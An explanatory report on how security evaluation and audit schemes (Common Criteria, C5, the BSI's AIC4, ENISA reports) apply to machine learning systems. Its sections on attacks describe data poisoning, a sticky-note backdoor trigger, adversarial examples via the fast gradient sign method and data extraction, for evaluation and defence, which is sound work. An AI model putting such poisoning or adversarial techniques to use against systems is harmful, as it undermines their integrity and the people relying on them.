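# Security evaluation criteria for machine learning systems

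## Why trained models do not fit ordinary security evaluation

Security evaluation is the independent examination of an information technology (IT) product or service against criteria set in advance. Buyers use the results when they cannot inspect the product or service themselves, such as when a ministry chooses smart cards or a hospital moves patient records to a cloud provider. Security usually means confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the service works when users need it).

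Since about 2019, public authorities, standards committees and test organisations have tried to extend this practice to systems with a machine learning (ML) component, a part whose behaviour a developer fitted to data instead of writing it out as a program. Spam filters, face recognition at border gates and traffic sign recognition in cars all contain such parts. The existing methods work poorly for these systems, for reasons that depend on how evaluators examine ordinary products and how auditors examine cloud services.

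### Evaluating a product under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Government agencies from twelve countries, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), share the copyright in the Common Criteria (2022) with the international standards bodies. The current edition of Part 1, the general model, dates from May 2026, according to ISO (2026).

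The standard offers catalogues of requirements rather than a list of features that every secure product must have. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from the evaluation firm atsec, explains that a developer uses these catalogues to assemble claims about one product, and an evaluator then checks the product against those claims. The developer sets out the claims in a document called the security target, which first defines the target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration under examination. The developer then reasons from threats and assumptions about the surroundings to security objectives that answer the threats, and finally to requirements, all of which appear in the contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). For a login component, the threat might be a stranger guessing passwords, the objective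 might be that only registered users get in, and one of the requirements might be that the account locks after five failed attempts. When many products of one type need similar claims, a group of buyers or vendors can write a reusable set, called a protection profile.

Next the evaluator examines the functional specification, which describes the purpose, permitted inputs, effects and error messages of each of the product's interfaces. The evaluator checks that it is complete enough and agrees with the security target. The developer then hands over tests tied to the interfaces, and the evaluator repeats some of them and devises others. Somebody writes down the expected result of every test before running it, and the developer has to explain or repair any departure from that result.

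In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluator acts as an attacker, looking up known weaknesses, studying the documentation for new ones and trying to break in. How hard the evaluator tries depends on the attack potential the product should withstand. The Common Criteria define attack potential as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability, based on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation and on circumstances such as the time available. The evaluator then reports a verdict to the authority that runs the scheme, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate.

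Schemes differ in emphasis, and ISO/IEC (2022) distinguish an attack-based from a specification-based approach. Even an evaluator who mostly attacks needs written claims to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Part 1 of the Common Criteria also warns buyers that an evaluation has meaning only for the properties that the evaluators examined and the methods they used. An unsuitable method "can result in meaningless evaluation results". One kind of component already falls outside the standard, since it has no criteria for the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms. A scheme that needs the mathematics checked must arrange for that separately.

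### Auditing a cloud provider under C5

A cloud service changes often, and its customers rarely know how it works inside. The BSI therefore took a different approach in 2016 with C5, a catalogue of criteria for cloud security. The agency set security goals and let providers decide how to meet them, since cloud architectures vary too much for a standard list of measures. The BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) covers 17 areas, from staff and physical security to cryptography and incident handling. Under C5, the auditor examines the provider's controls, which are measures that make a harmful event less likely or help detect it, such as a rule that departing administrators lose their access within a day.

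The auditors are mostly accountants, and they work under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. The standard has two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, and the BSI expects the higher one, reasonable. Normally the provider's management describes its controls and signs a statement that they meet the criteria, and the auditor checks the statement for material errors. A provider without a detailed enough description can ask for a direct examination, in which the auditor gathers the facts by interviewing staff and reading records.

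In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls, as they stood on a single date, were suitable for meeting the criteria. A Type 2 report covers a period and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. For the rule about departing administrators, a Type 1 auditor would judge whether the procedure was suitable, while a Type 2 auditor would also pick some people who left during the period and check when their accounts were closed. The BSI considers only the Type 2 examination informative enough, but it accepts Type 1 for a service's first audit and advises against ever doing several in a row. The heise online article *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that Germany's digital healthcare system requires Type 2, though it incorrectly calls this a "certification".

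A certificate records a certification body's decision that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. A C5 audit ends in an attestation, a report with the auditor's opinion, and there is neither a seal nor an expiry date, as the cloud company centron's *Compliance* page points out. According to the BSI's *C5 introduction*, the agency does not select the auditors or check their reports. Customers have to read the report and decide whether the results are good enough for them. The auditor lists the tests performed and every deviation. However, a provider can choose to leave a subcontractor's controls out of the examination and describe only how it monitors the subcontractor.

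The BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. It has 168 criteria, up from 121 in the 2020 edition. According to centron, all attestations must use it from 1 June 2027.

### A component without a specification

A password-checking program receives a user name and a string of characters, and it must let the user in if and only if the string is the password registered under that name. The evaluator can't try every string but doesn't need to, because the specification determines the correct result for any string. The evaluator can therefore test unusual cases, such as an empty string, one of ten thousand characters, or the right password with a space after it, and know beforehand what should happen. If the program admits a user with a wrong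 password, it has a defect. The developer looks for the faulty line and fixes it, and the evaluator runs the test again.

An image classifier that sorts camera pictures into types of traffic sign is much harder to evaluate. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), an early and thorough account of the problem by three BSI staff members, reviews research on attacks against "connectionist" systems, their term for neural networks and similar models that acquire their behaviour through training. One table compares the number of possible inputs for some common networks. VGG-16, an image recognition network, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours at 8 bits each. Each picture is therefore 1,204,224 bits, which allows 2^1,204,224 possible pictures. Even LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, has 2^6272 possible inputs.

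Size alone would be bearable, since there are also more passwords than anyone could try. What is missing is the rule. Nobody can write down which of those pictures show a stop sign. The developer has a collection of pictures with the right label attached to each, and a target for the average error. With n test pictures x₁ to xₙ, correct labels y₁ to yₙ and a model f, the measured error rate is

error rate = (number of pictures with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n.

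Suppose the developer promises an error rate of at most 2 per cent and measures 1.5 per cent on 10,000 pictures. The model got 150 of them wrong and met its requirement. An evaluator then finds another picture, a stop sign that the model labels as a speed limit. The label is wrong, but it doesn't contradict the documentation, which allows for some errors. The evaluator therefore cannot call it a defect in the sense that the wrongly accepted password is one. The developer also cannot fix this error in isolation, because there is no line of code for stop signs, and retraining changes parameters (VGG-16 has about 135 million) on which the answers to all other pictures also depend.

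The evaluator can check the error rate by collecting new pictures and counting the errors again. That is a legitimate test, but the rate is an average over pictures like those in the collection, while an attacker looks for one picture that fools the model. Berghoff and colleagues therefore call the guarantees from a test set merely heuristic. A good score is a reason to expect good performance on similar data, but it does not prove that the model is correct or robust. A model can also score well for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, the photographs of yield signs carry a text tag, and the model relies more on the tag than on the sign.

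In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) explain that developers often choose machine learning because they do not understand a problem well enough to formulate and solve it by hand. This also makes it hard to write a better specification. A complete specification for recognising a stop sign would come close to being the program that nobody managed to write. Developers can still write partial specifications, such as requiring that the answer stay the same when the picture gets slightly darker, and the makers of biometric products have experience with statistical requirements. Brajovic and colleagues add that, besides the model's function, someone has to verify for certification that the training and test data represent the situations in which the model will work, which is a judgement about the world outside the product.

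The auditor of a cloud service seems better placed, because they can check whether a provider tests its model regularly, on suitable data and with proper records, without having to define a stop sign. The BSI later took this approach with AIC4, which adds criteria for machine learning to C5, as the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains. But an auditor's opinion on controls covers only what the provider does, and a conscientious provider may still operate a model that an attacker can fool.

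### What can go wrong, and when

Berghoff and colleagues divide a model's life into planning, data acquisition, training, testing and operation, but concede that in practice developers move back and forth between these phases and rely heavily on intuition. Problems can arise as early as planning, when a developer decides to start from a network that someone else has trained.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves, and it happens mainly during data acquisition. Testing reveals an attack that raises the overall error rate, but an attack on only the pictures of stop signs is harder to notice because they make up a small part of the test set. A backdoor is the hardest to catch. The attacker adds pictures with a particular trigger and a false label, such as pictures of stop signs that have a yellow sticky note on them and are labelled as a speed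 limit of 100. After training, the model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but every stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit. The error rate barely changes because natural pictures almost never contain the trigger. If one picture in a million did, a random test set of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any. Reading the model's parameters does not help much either, because no human can translate them into reasons.

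An attacker with access to the developer's computers can achieve the same result during training, or by retraining a finished model without seeing the original data. Ordinary IT security measures, such as access controls and logs, are the remedy for these attacks. They help less when a developer buys a data set that somebody poisoned before the sale. Checking the seller's signature shows that the data arrived unchanged, but not whether they were sound when the seller sent them.

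Adversarial examples appear in operation. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the model errs. The fast gradient sign method, an early recipe, shows how little is needed. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss L, a number that expresses how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture x to increase the loss:

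x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows in which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the model, but keeping the model secret offers limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute on similar data, querying the real system for labels if necessary, and build adversarial examples against the substitute. These examples often work on the original too, a property researchers call transferability. Attacks on physical objects take more effort because viewing angles, dirty sensors and temperature interfere, but several research groups have made them work by optimising for such disturbances. The change does not always have to be invisible either, because nobody looks at some inputs, such as the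 individual data packets that a network monitor classifies.

Berghoff and colleagues favour the explanation that adversarial examples exist because natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. Training covers almost none of the rest, so the model's boundary between "stop sign" and "speed limit" only approximates the correct one. Adversarial examples lie where the two boundaries differ. They rarely turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for them efficiently and, in realistic systems, almost always finds one close to the original picture. Functional tests would miss them, so they seem to belong in the vulnerability analysis. But if a competent evaluator nearly always finds one, the result does not distinguish a good product from a bad one. To reach a useful verdict, evaluators would have to specify how much alteration the model should withstand.

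Extraction is an attack on confidentiality. The attacker recovers information about the training data from the finished model, for example about patients whose records were used to train a medical prediction system. Access controls may not stop data that entered during training from leaking in operation, since the attacker can sometimes extract it using only the queries that any customer may send. Berghoff and colleagues mention the danger but largely set it aside because their subject is integrity.

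Drift is a change, after deployment, in the input data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and it can happen without an attacker. The inputs change, for example, when a car maker starts selling in a country where signs look different. The correct label for the same picture changes when a transport ministry gives an existing sign a new meaning. The software stays the same in both cases, so a certificate for a fixed version would still identify it correctly, but the error rate behind the certificate would be out of date. Berghoff and colleagues ask for a fresh evaluation whenever such conditions change. They worry more about models that keep learning in operation, because each update produces a version that nobody has evaluated and gives attackers another opportunity for poisoning. For these models, they suggest repeating the evaluation at regular checkpoints, though they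 admit the cost may be high.

### What the BSI authors proposed in 2020

Berghoff and colleagues based their advice on a survey of the literature up to early 2020 and ran no experiments of their own. The survey's most consistent finding was that defences fail once the attacker knows about them. Adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data, makes a model more robust against particular attacks, but no defence known at the time held in general against attackers who adapt. They therefore concluded that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows the defence, as cryptographers assume attackers know their ciphers, and that the worst case is an attacker who knows the whole model.

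They also wanted evaluators to describe each attack by its goal, the knowledge it requires, its cost and the available countermeasures. This resembles the Common Criteria's concept of attack potential. An attack that someone can automate and launch remotely deserves more concern than one that works only in a laboratory, and an attacker with a cheaper conventional way in will probably take it. For damage, they offered only a scale of low, medium and high.

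Since no single defence suffices, one proposal is to combine measures at several levels, most of them outside the model. A guard who watches several border gates will notice a traveller in bizarre glasses even if the face recognition system fails to flag them. Several models of different design can vote, although attacks often transfer between models, which limits the gain. Developers can choose the smallest model that does the job, or split a large one into modules small enough to verify.

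The most useful proposal for an auditor is that developers log the data, settings and intermediate results of training, and protect the log with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. Nobody could inspect the model itself and tell whether its training data had been poisoned, but an outsider could later use the log to confirm, with high probability, that nobody poisoned the data along the way. This works only if the original source is trustworthy and the outsider can see at least a sample of the original data.

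Berghoff and colleagues were unsure whether it would ever be possible to certify formally that an arbitrary AI system works correctly, and thought guarantees might remain probabilistic. They suggested modeling approval on the driving test, which enforces a certain standard without ensuring that the driver never causes an accident. The comparison suits accidental errors better than attacks, because an attacker can try attacks in private on a substitute model until one succeeds, and nobody can copy a driver in this way. For particularly safety-critical uses, they were willing to consider a ban on purely learned systems that cannot guarantee an acceptable level of risk.

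## The first catalogue: Germany's AIC4, 2021

The BSI began preparing for audits of machine learning in 2019, when it set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work on criteria, methods and tools for testing AI systems. On 2 February 2021, two months before the European Commission proposed its regulation on AI, the BSI published what it calls an initial result of that work, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021). The catalogue sets a baseline of security for cloud services that use machine learning, from development through to operation.

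In July 2020 an expert group set up by the European Commission had already published ALTAI, a list of questions with which companies can assess their own AI systems on ethical, environmental and legal matters as well as technical ones. The BSI points out that an auditor cannot formally check such a list. AIC4 covers only information security, but in a form that an auditor can work through. The two can also complement each other, since a company that builds another provider's cloud service into its own product would struggle to answer ALTAI's security questions without an audit report from that provider.

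Using AIC4 is voluntary. The BSI suggests that providers consider an audit if their service uses machine learning heavily or in places that could affect its information security, or if customers need to know how the service uses machine learning to judge whether it suits them.

The BSI wrote the criteria with three techniques in mind. Boosting trains a series of simple models, each concentrating on the errors of the ones before it. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of adjustable calculations. Typical applications are sorting images and processing text or speech. The BSI did not focus on federated learning or reinforcement learning. In federated learning, several parties train a common model while each keeps its own data. A provider cannot document data it never sees, and the BSI concedes that the data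 management criteria would need changes. Parts of the catalogue would also need adapting for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

### How AIC4 builds on C5

AIC4 contains only criteria specific to AI and leaves everything else to C5. The BSI illustrates this division with one pair of criteria. C5 criterion OIS-06 requires the provider to run a systematic risk management process, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 adds that this process must consider AI-specific attacks. A provider could satisfy OIS-06 with a list of risks such as power cuts, stolen laptops and malicious administrators. Under SR-02, the list must also include training data poisoning, input perturbation, and the extraction of data from the finished model, which the BSI mentions explicitly.

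The arrangement saves auditors work. Hendrik Reese of the audit firm PwC, quoted by the chatbot maker Cognigy, says auditors can concentrate on AI-specific matters and refer to existing C5 controls for the rest, such as how the provider operates the service. If a C5 auditor has already checked that departing staff lose their access on time, an AIC4 auditor has less left to check when establishing who can change the training data.

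Accounts differ on how strictly AIC4 requires C5. The audit firm KPMG tells clients that an AIC4 audit is possible only with a valid C5 attestation. Waldemar Mach, a Deutsche Telekom product manager quoted in T Cloud Public's *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog*, describes the requirement as hosting on C5-compliant infrastructure. This is weaker, because an AI company can rent space in a C5-audited data centre while its own developers work without C5 controls. The BSI calls C5 a prerequisite but adds that, in principle, a provider could combine AIC4 with another comparable catalogue for cloud services. It advises customers that they usually need both reports, since the C5 report covers conventional IT security and the AIC4 report covers the risks that come with the model.

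### Thirty-nine criteria in seven areas

The fullest summary of the criteria comes from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS (2021), which compared AIC4 with other requirements for trustworthy AI. The summary lists 39 criteria by title. The table gives the number in each area, with one example.

| Area | Number of criteria | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness | 7 | Testing of Model Robustness | Attack its own model with manipulated inputs |
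| Performance and functionality | 10 | Definition of Performance Requirements | Set performance goals that suit the application |
| Reliability | 6 | Logging of Model Requests | Keep records that help to trace failures and incidents |
| Data quality | 6 | Data Annotation | Set requirements for the accuracy of labels |
| Data management | 4 | Data Access Management | Control who can get at the data |
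| Explainability | 2 | Assessment of the required Degree of Explainability | Work out how much explanation the application needs |
| Bias | 4 | Continuous Bias Assessment | Test service and data regularly for critical bias |

The BSI labels each criterion with letters for its area and a number, such as DM-02 for data access management, and adds information on how a provider can meet it. The requirements are mostly instructions to do something and record it. The provider has to define performance goals, test the model, document where its data came from, and correct any problems found. Fraunhofer IAIS's summary uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" where a product specification would have a number. As the institute describes them, none of the 39 criteria sets a minimum accuracy or specifies how strong an attack the model must withstand.

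Security and robustness is the area closest to the attacks that worried Berghoff and colleagues. The provider must watch for new threats and reassess them regularly. It must also attack the learning process by poisoning the training data, and attack the finished model with adversarial examples, which are manipulated inputs. It then takes countermeasures in the model's design, training and operation, and deals with the remaining risks.

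The criteria for performance and functionality resemble ordinary quality management. The provider chooses a model that suits the task, trains and evaluates it by recognised methods, and corrects problems such as overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. According to Cognigy, the BSI's proposed metrics include accuracy, error rate and sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that the model finds. In operation, the provider monitors performance, reviews complaints and failure reports, and retrains the model if necessary. Drift is one of several possible reasons for a decline in performance. Humans must also be able to change the service's decisions.

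Under reliability, the provider must notice irregular use of the service, restrict who may overwrite its outputs, and back up the model as well as the data. It must also add each incident to the risk assessment as a new threat scenario. Otherwise, it could treat repeated uses of the same trick as unrelated failures.

Two areas concern data. Under data quality, the provider sets quality requirements for the data used in development and operation, and applies them when selecting data, labelling them and dividing them into training and test sets. If customers can supply their own data, the provider must tell them the requirements. Under data management, DM-02 requires suitable access control, and other criteria require the provider to document where its data come from and assess whether the sources are credible.

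Explainability has only two criteria, EX-01 and EX-02. The provider first analyses whether anyone needs an explanation of the model's decisions, given what the service is for and how critical it is. If so, the provider chooses methods for producing explanations, tests them and describes their limitations. A provider that can justify finding no such need has much less to do.

The last area, bias, is covered only where it affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions such as whether a service treats people fairly. The provider assesses where bias might arise, measures it, reduces what it cannot tolerate and tells users what remains.

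### One service through an audit

A hypothetical example shows how these criteria fit together. A company offers insurers a cloud service that uses a deep neural network to sort photographs of damaged cars into minor damage, repairable damage and total loss. Insurers pay quickly on clear cases and send an appraiser to the rest. The company already has a C5 report and now wants an AIC4 report covering January to June.

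The management begins by describing the service, including what the network does, where it runs, which photographs the company trained it on, and which controls are in place. For SR-02, the security team adds three attacks to its list of risks. A claimant might alter a photograph so that a scratched door counts as a total loss. A dishonest repair shop might send false corrections, which the company would then use to retrain the network. A customer might query the network to try to recover training photographs, some of which show number plates.

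The company then sets two targets. The network must classify at least 94 per cent of test photographs correctly without an attack, and at least 70 per cent when an attacker may change each colour value of a photograph by at most 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The share classified correctly under such an attack is called robust accuracy. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the network classifies 951 correctly without an attack and 730 with one, so it meets both targets.

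The poisoning test goes less well. When the team mixes a few false corrections into a copy of the training data and retrains the network, the network starts to miss total losses. The company therefore requires an appraiser to approve every correction before it enters the training data. Under the bias criteria, the team finds that the network exaggerates damage in photographs taken at night. This is a security problem as well as a quality problem, because a claimant who notices it will take the photographs after dark. The team collects more night photographs and retrains the network. For EX-01, it concludes that appraisers need to see which part of a photograph led to a verdict, so it provides coloured maps of the important areas. It notes in the description that the maps sometimes highlight the background.

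An AIC4 audit can take the same forms as a C5 audit, and KPMG's page on IT assurance lists both under ISAE 3000. In this case the auditor does a Type 2 examination. The auditor reads the risk list and the minutes of the meetings that updated it, and checks everyone with access to the training data against the list of current staff. For the robustness test, the auditor checks the date, the data, the strength of the attack and the version of the network, because a good result for a version the company retired in February is little evidence of how robust the network was in June. An engineer can repeat the test while the auditor watches.

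The company received 400 corrections during the six months. The auditor picks 25 at random, looks for an appraiser's approval of each, and finds that 2 have none. The report will list this as a deviation. If 20 of the 400 corrections lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 27 per cent of the time. The sample therefore supports an opinion about whether the control generally worked, but the auditor could still have missed a few poisoned corrections.

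An AIC4 auditor examines the company's controls, including its tests. A Common Criteria evaluator would also look for attacks the company had not thought of.

Published C5 documents show roughly what the insurer receives. SEEBURGER's *Bescheinigung eines unabhängigen Wirtschaftsprüfers über die Prüfung nach ISAE 3000 Type 2* (2025), an auditor's opinion on a German software company's cloud services, covers 11 June to 10 December 2025. It is addressed to the company's management and assesses the description of the service and the design, implementation and effectiveness of its controls. HLB Stückmann's *IDW PS 860* (2024) is an audit firm's report on a statement by Arvato Systems' management about its cloud service Avvia. It concerns only the suitability of the controls on one day, 30 June 2024. A buyer could easily confuse the two kinds of report, so the date or period on the cover is worth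 checking first.

An AIC4 report should also state what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and where it ends, as the BSI expects. Here the insurer reads that the result holds for 73 per cent of photographs when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps. The figure is correct, but it covers only very small changes, which may not be the insurer's concern. If nobody looks at the photograph before the insurer pays, a claimant doesn't need to make imperceptible changes and can add a crumpled wing with ordinary editing software, which goes far beyond 2 steps. Even from a favourable report, the insurer could reasonably conclude that it should send an appraiser to every total loss.

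### Who chooses the yardstick

The main objection to AIC4 is that the provider decides how strong an attacker to plan for. The company in the example meets its target of 70 per cent when the attacker may change each colour value by 2 steps. Suppose the same network classifies only 210 of the 1,000 photographs correctly when the limit is 8 steps. The company would have failed if it had set its target at that limit, and it can document either choice honestly. The provider also sets the performance goals, defines what good data are and determines how much explanation its customers need.

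The Common Criteria also leave the claims to the developer, but buyers can insist on a protection profile, and a certification body decides on the result. AIC4 has no certification procedure, and the main limit on the provider's freedom is the word "appropriate". An auditor can object that a target is too low for the application, but doing so requires knowing what a reasonable target would be, and the accountants who do most of these audits were not trained to judge that.

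The BSI had good reason not to set numerical values. Fraunhofer IAIS observes that concrete, quantitative criteria depend on a system's purpose and technique, so bodies that write general requirements usually keep them abstract. For example, the same minimum accuracy would not make sense for a chatbot for football tickets and a network that reads X-rays. The European Commission faced the same difficulty in its 2021 proposal, which required high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without specifying the level.

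The BSI acknowledges the provider's influence, most openly on explainability. Because the provider's decisions largely shape what EX-01 and EX-02 mean in practice, the agency requires special transparency there. The report must describe the need the provider identified, the measures it took and their limitations. The BSI answers the wider objection similarly, saying that the audit shows customers what they normally cannot see and lets each of them judge whether the level of security is enough for the intended use. A report does not by itself mean that the service's robustness or data quality is adequate, and the customer bears the remaining risks. The agency advises customers to request reports regularly, such as every year, and to analyse them in depth.

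This answer is convincing for a large bank whose machine learning specialists can see that "2 steps" is too weak a test, but much less so for a small insurer that buys the service because it has no such specialists. Transparency also does little to help customers compare providers. If one provider reports 73 per cent at 2 steps and a competitor reports 60 per cent at 4 steps, customers can't tell whose network is more robust without running new tests.

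Later work has tried to have auditors examine the criteria themselves. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, presents itself as a complement to AIC4 and offers a more concrete procedure for arguing that a particular application's safeguards are adequate. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that an audit should begin with a clearly defined claim about robustness rather than with whichever test is available. The claim and its scope should then stay linked to the test settings, system version, evidence and findings. In the invented case, the company would have to start from a claim such as "a claimant with ordinary editing software cannot turn minor damage into a total loss". It would then be clear that the 2-step test is evidence for a different claim.

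A buyer can get some of this under AIC4 by stating a claim in the contract and asking the provider to set its targets accordingly. One criterion requires the provider to meet contractually agreed performance requirements. But this works only for buyers with the expertise to formulate the claim and the bargaining power to insist on it.

### What the BSI leaves open

On its page for the 2021 catalogue, the BSI writes that independent auditors can reliably assess the baseline the catalogue sets. In its FAQ, however, it writes that researchers have yet to clarify many fundamental questions about robustness, especially for neural networks, so how far robustness can be audited remains open. It writes the same about explainability. The two positions are compatible if the baseline consists of the provider's activities. An auditor can reliably establish that the provider analysed what a lack of robustness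 would mean, took measures to improve it and told customers about the limits, but it is harder to establish how robust the resulting model is.

An AIC4 audit also does not establish that the provider handles personal data lawfully. The provider has to protect training data against unauthorised access and consider attacks that extract it from the model, but a company could do both with photographs it had no right to collect.

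As with C5, the BSI takes no part in the audits, although the catalogue recommends qualifications for auditors. Auditors do not notify the agency of audits or send it their reports, so a poor report can circulate without the BSI learning of it. The agency hoped that AIC4 would contribute to European certification schemes and wanted to use it to bring German and European ideas into international standards.

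The BSI has decided not to update the current version of the catalogue because international work on test criteria and methods is still under way and changing fast. That decision fits awkwardly with another answer on the same page, where the BSI promises that a revision will cover federated and reinforcement learning. These gaps will remain until the BSI reverses its decision.

The BSI wrote AIC4 as an extension of the 2020 edition of C5. The new edition, C5:2026, includes requirements from the planned EU scheme for cloud services, according to Digital Policy Alert. Once it becomes compulsory in June 2027, anyone who also wants an AIC4 audit will have to work out how AIC4's 2021 criteria fit the new catalogue.

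### Who has been audited

Nobody reports audits to the BSI, so the agency has no register of them, and what the public learns depends on what providers choose to announce. The best documented case dates from the catalogue's first months. On 15 June 2021 Cognigy, a German company whose software runs chatbots and telephone assistants, announced that PwC had tested its product against AIC4. Deutsche Telekom, which sells that product as part of its Conversational AI Suite, also announced a successful audit. In *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs*, Riepl quotes Petra Justenhoven of PwC Germany as saying that the audit at Deutsche Telekom confirmed compliance with the criteria. It is unclear from the announcements whether PwC wrote one report or two.

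They also omit nearly everything that the BSI wants customers to look at, including the type of report, the period it covered, the targets the companies set for themselves and any deviations PwC found. Cognigy offered a white paper with insights from its audit, which is useful for companies preparing for their own, but it does not replace the auditor's list of tests.

Instead of these details, readers got some claims that an AIC4 audit cannot support. The headline of *AIC4 Tested*, the Cognigy release by Poggemann (2021), calls the product "Officially Certified", though no certification procedure exists. KPMG also offers help with obtaining "AIC4 certification". T Cloud Public attributes the result to a "BSI report", though the BSI had no part in the audit. Poggemann, a co-founder of Cognigy, describes the chatbots as unprejudiced and compliant with European data protection law in the same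 sentence that mentions the AIC4 test. The audit deals with bias only as a security problem and does not establish that data processing is lawful. Cognigy's own overview of the seven areas is more careful, explaining that AIC4 is not designed to judge bias from an ethical perspective.

The case also shows why the BSI leaves so much to the customer. One chatbot on the platform answers fans' questions about tickets and travel to home games of the basketball club Telekom Baskets Bonn. If somebody manipulates it, a few people may miss a match. In a German-language flyer issued in December 2025, Deutsche Telekom suggests much more serious uses for the suite, such as calculating insurance premiums and giving information about medicines. It also states there that the Cognigy platform meets the AIC4 criteria, without distinguishing between these uses. A level of robustness that is adequate for ticket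 questions may be too low for questions about medicines, and a hospital could find out only from the report which level the provider aimed for.

The flyer gives no date for the audit behind its statement. In 2021 Mach said that Telekom would have the test repeated regularly, and it may have done so. The product has changed since then. The 2021 announcements described software that recognises what a caller wants, while the flyer offers a choice of large language models and agents that use a customer's other IT systems to complete tasks. Large language models are deep neural networks that process text, so they fall within the range of techniques the BSI had in mind. But a company that runs a chatbot often rents the model from another company and has never seen the training data, which makes it hard to document where the data came from or check its labels. A customer would need to ask Telekom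 for the latest report and check whether it covers the language models.

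## ENISA's search for what existing standards miss, 2020 to 2023

While the BSI was writing new criteria for machine learning and attaching them to a general catalogue, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was examining how much the general standards already cover. In four reports between December 2020 and June 2023, it listed what can go wrong with an AI system, collected protective measures, compared the needs of AI with existing standards and asked national authorities how well prepared they were. ENISA also works on the EU's certification schemes for IT security and later studied whether such a scheme could cover AI.

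### From threats to controls

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) maps the threats to AI systems. ENISA wrote it with a working group of 15 people from companies, universities and public authorities, including Christian Berghoff of the BSI. The report divides the life of an AI system into 12 phases and sorts what a company has to protect into six groups: data, models, people, processes, software tools, and supporting documents such as data policies. It sorts the threats into eight categories, ranging from deliberate abuse and eavesdropping to outages, disasters and legal problems.

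ENISA singled out the supply chain as a particular concern. A company may buy labelled data, start from a model someone else trained and use public code libraries, which means that much of what it has to protect comes from outsiders. ENISA called for a European "ecosystem" for secure AI that includes every element of this chain, but left the choice of protective measures to later work.

A year later, ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) supplied the measures. The agency reviewed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, interviewed the working group, and sorted 40 common algorithms by purpose and how they learn. It then identified threats, the vulnerabilities behind them, and controls to address those vulnerabilities. For poisoning, for example, one vulnerability is that nobody checks the training data for poisoned samples, and a matching control is to remove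 suspicious samples. The other main threats are adversarial examples, leaks of the model or its data, compromised software components, ordinary failures, and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker learns about a model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs.

The list has 37 controls, of which 11 are organisational, 10 are technical and 16 are specific to machine learning. ENISA drew on general security standards for the first two groups, so more than half of the list would look familiar to any security department. But the division is rough, since ENISA counts cleaning training data as an ordinary technical control.

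Many of the specialised controls have drawbacks. Enlarging the training set dilutes poisoning meant to degrade the model overall, but it is less effective against a backdoor. Making a model's decisions easier to understand can also make the model easier to fool. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, may greatly reduce performance. Hiding the model's confidence scores makes attacks harder, but attackers often need very little information. ENISA concluded that no single set of controls suits every system. It also found that nobody had validated the specialised controls in depth or standardised how to implement them, and called for benchmarks of their effectiveness. Without benchmarks, an auditor can confirm that a provider added adversarial examples to its training data, but has no accepted way to judge whether it added enough.

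### The argument that AI is software

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, March 2023) compared the security needs of AI with standards that existed or were in preparation. It was written for ENISA with the EU's planned AI Act in mind, and concentrated on the international bodies ISO and IEC and the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Another inventory had already listed more than 250 documents on AI. Outsiders could rarely read drafts, so Bezombes and colleagues had to judge many of these documents by little more than their titles.

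*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* first defines security narrowly, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components, data and processes. It treats AI as "in its essence software", so whatever applies to software can also apply to AI. General standards already protect software. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation should manage information security, from assessing risks to reviewing its own measures, and ISO/IEC 27002 lists controls. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, helps mainly with integrity and availability, because checking the quality of its data gives a company some protection against poisoning.

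On this view, much of what is missing is guidance. A general standard might require a company to prevent data manipulation without mentioning data poisoning. A data scientist who worries about poisoning may not realise that the standard applies, and a security officer who follows it may overlook the training data. A short document explaining that poisoning is a form of manipulation would help both. Bezombes and colleagues claim only that general standards, with such guidance, can partly reduce the risks.

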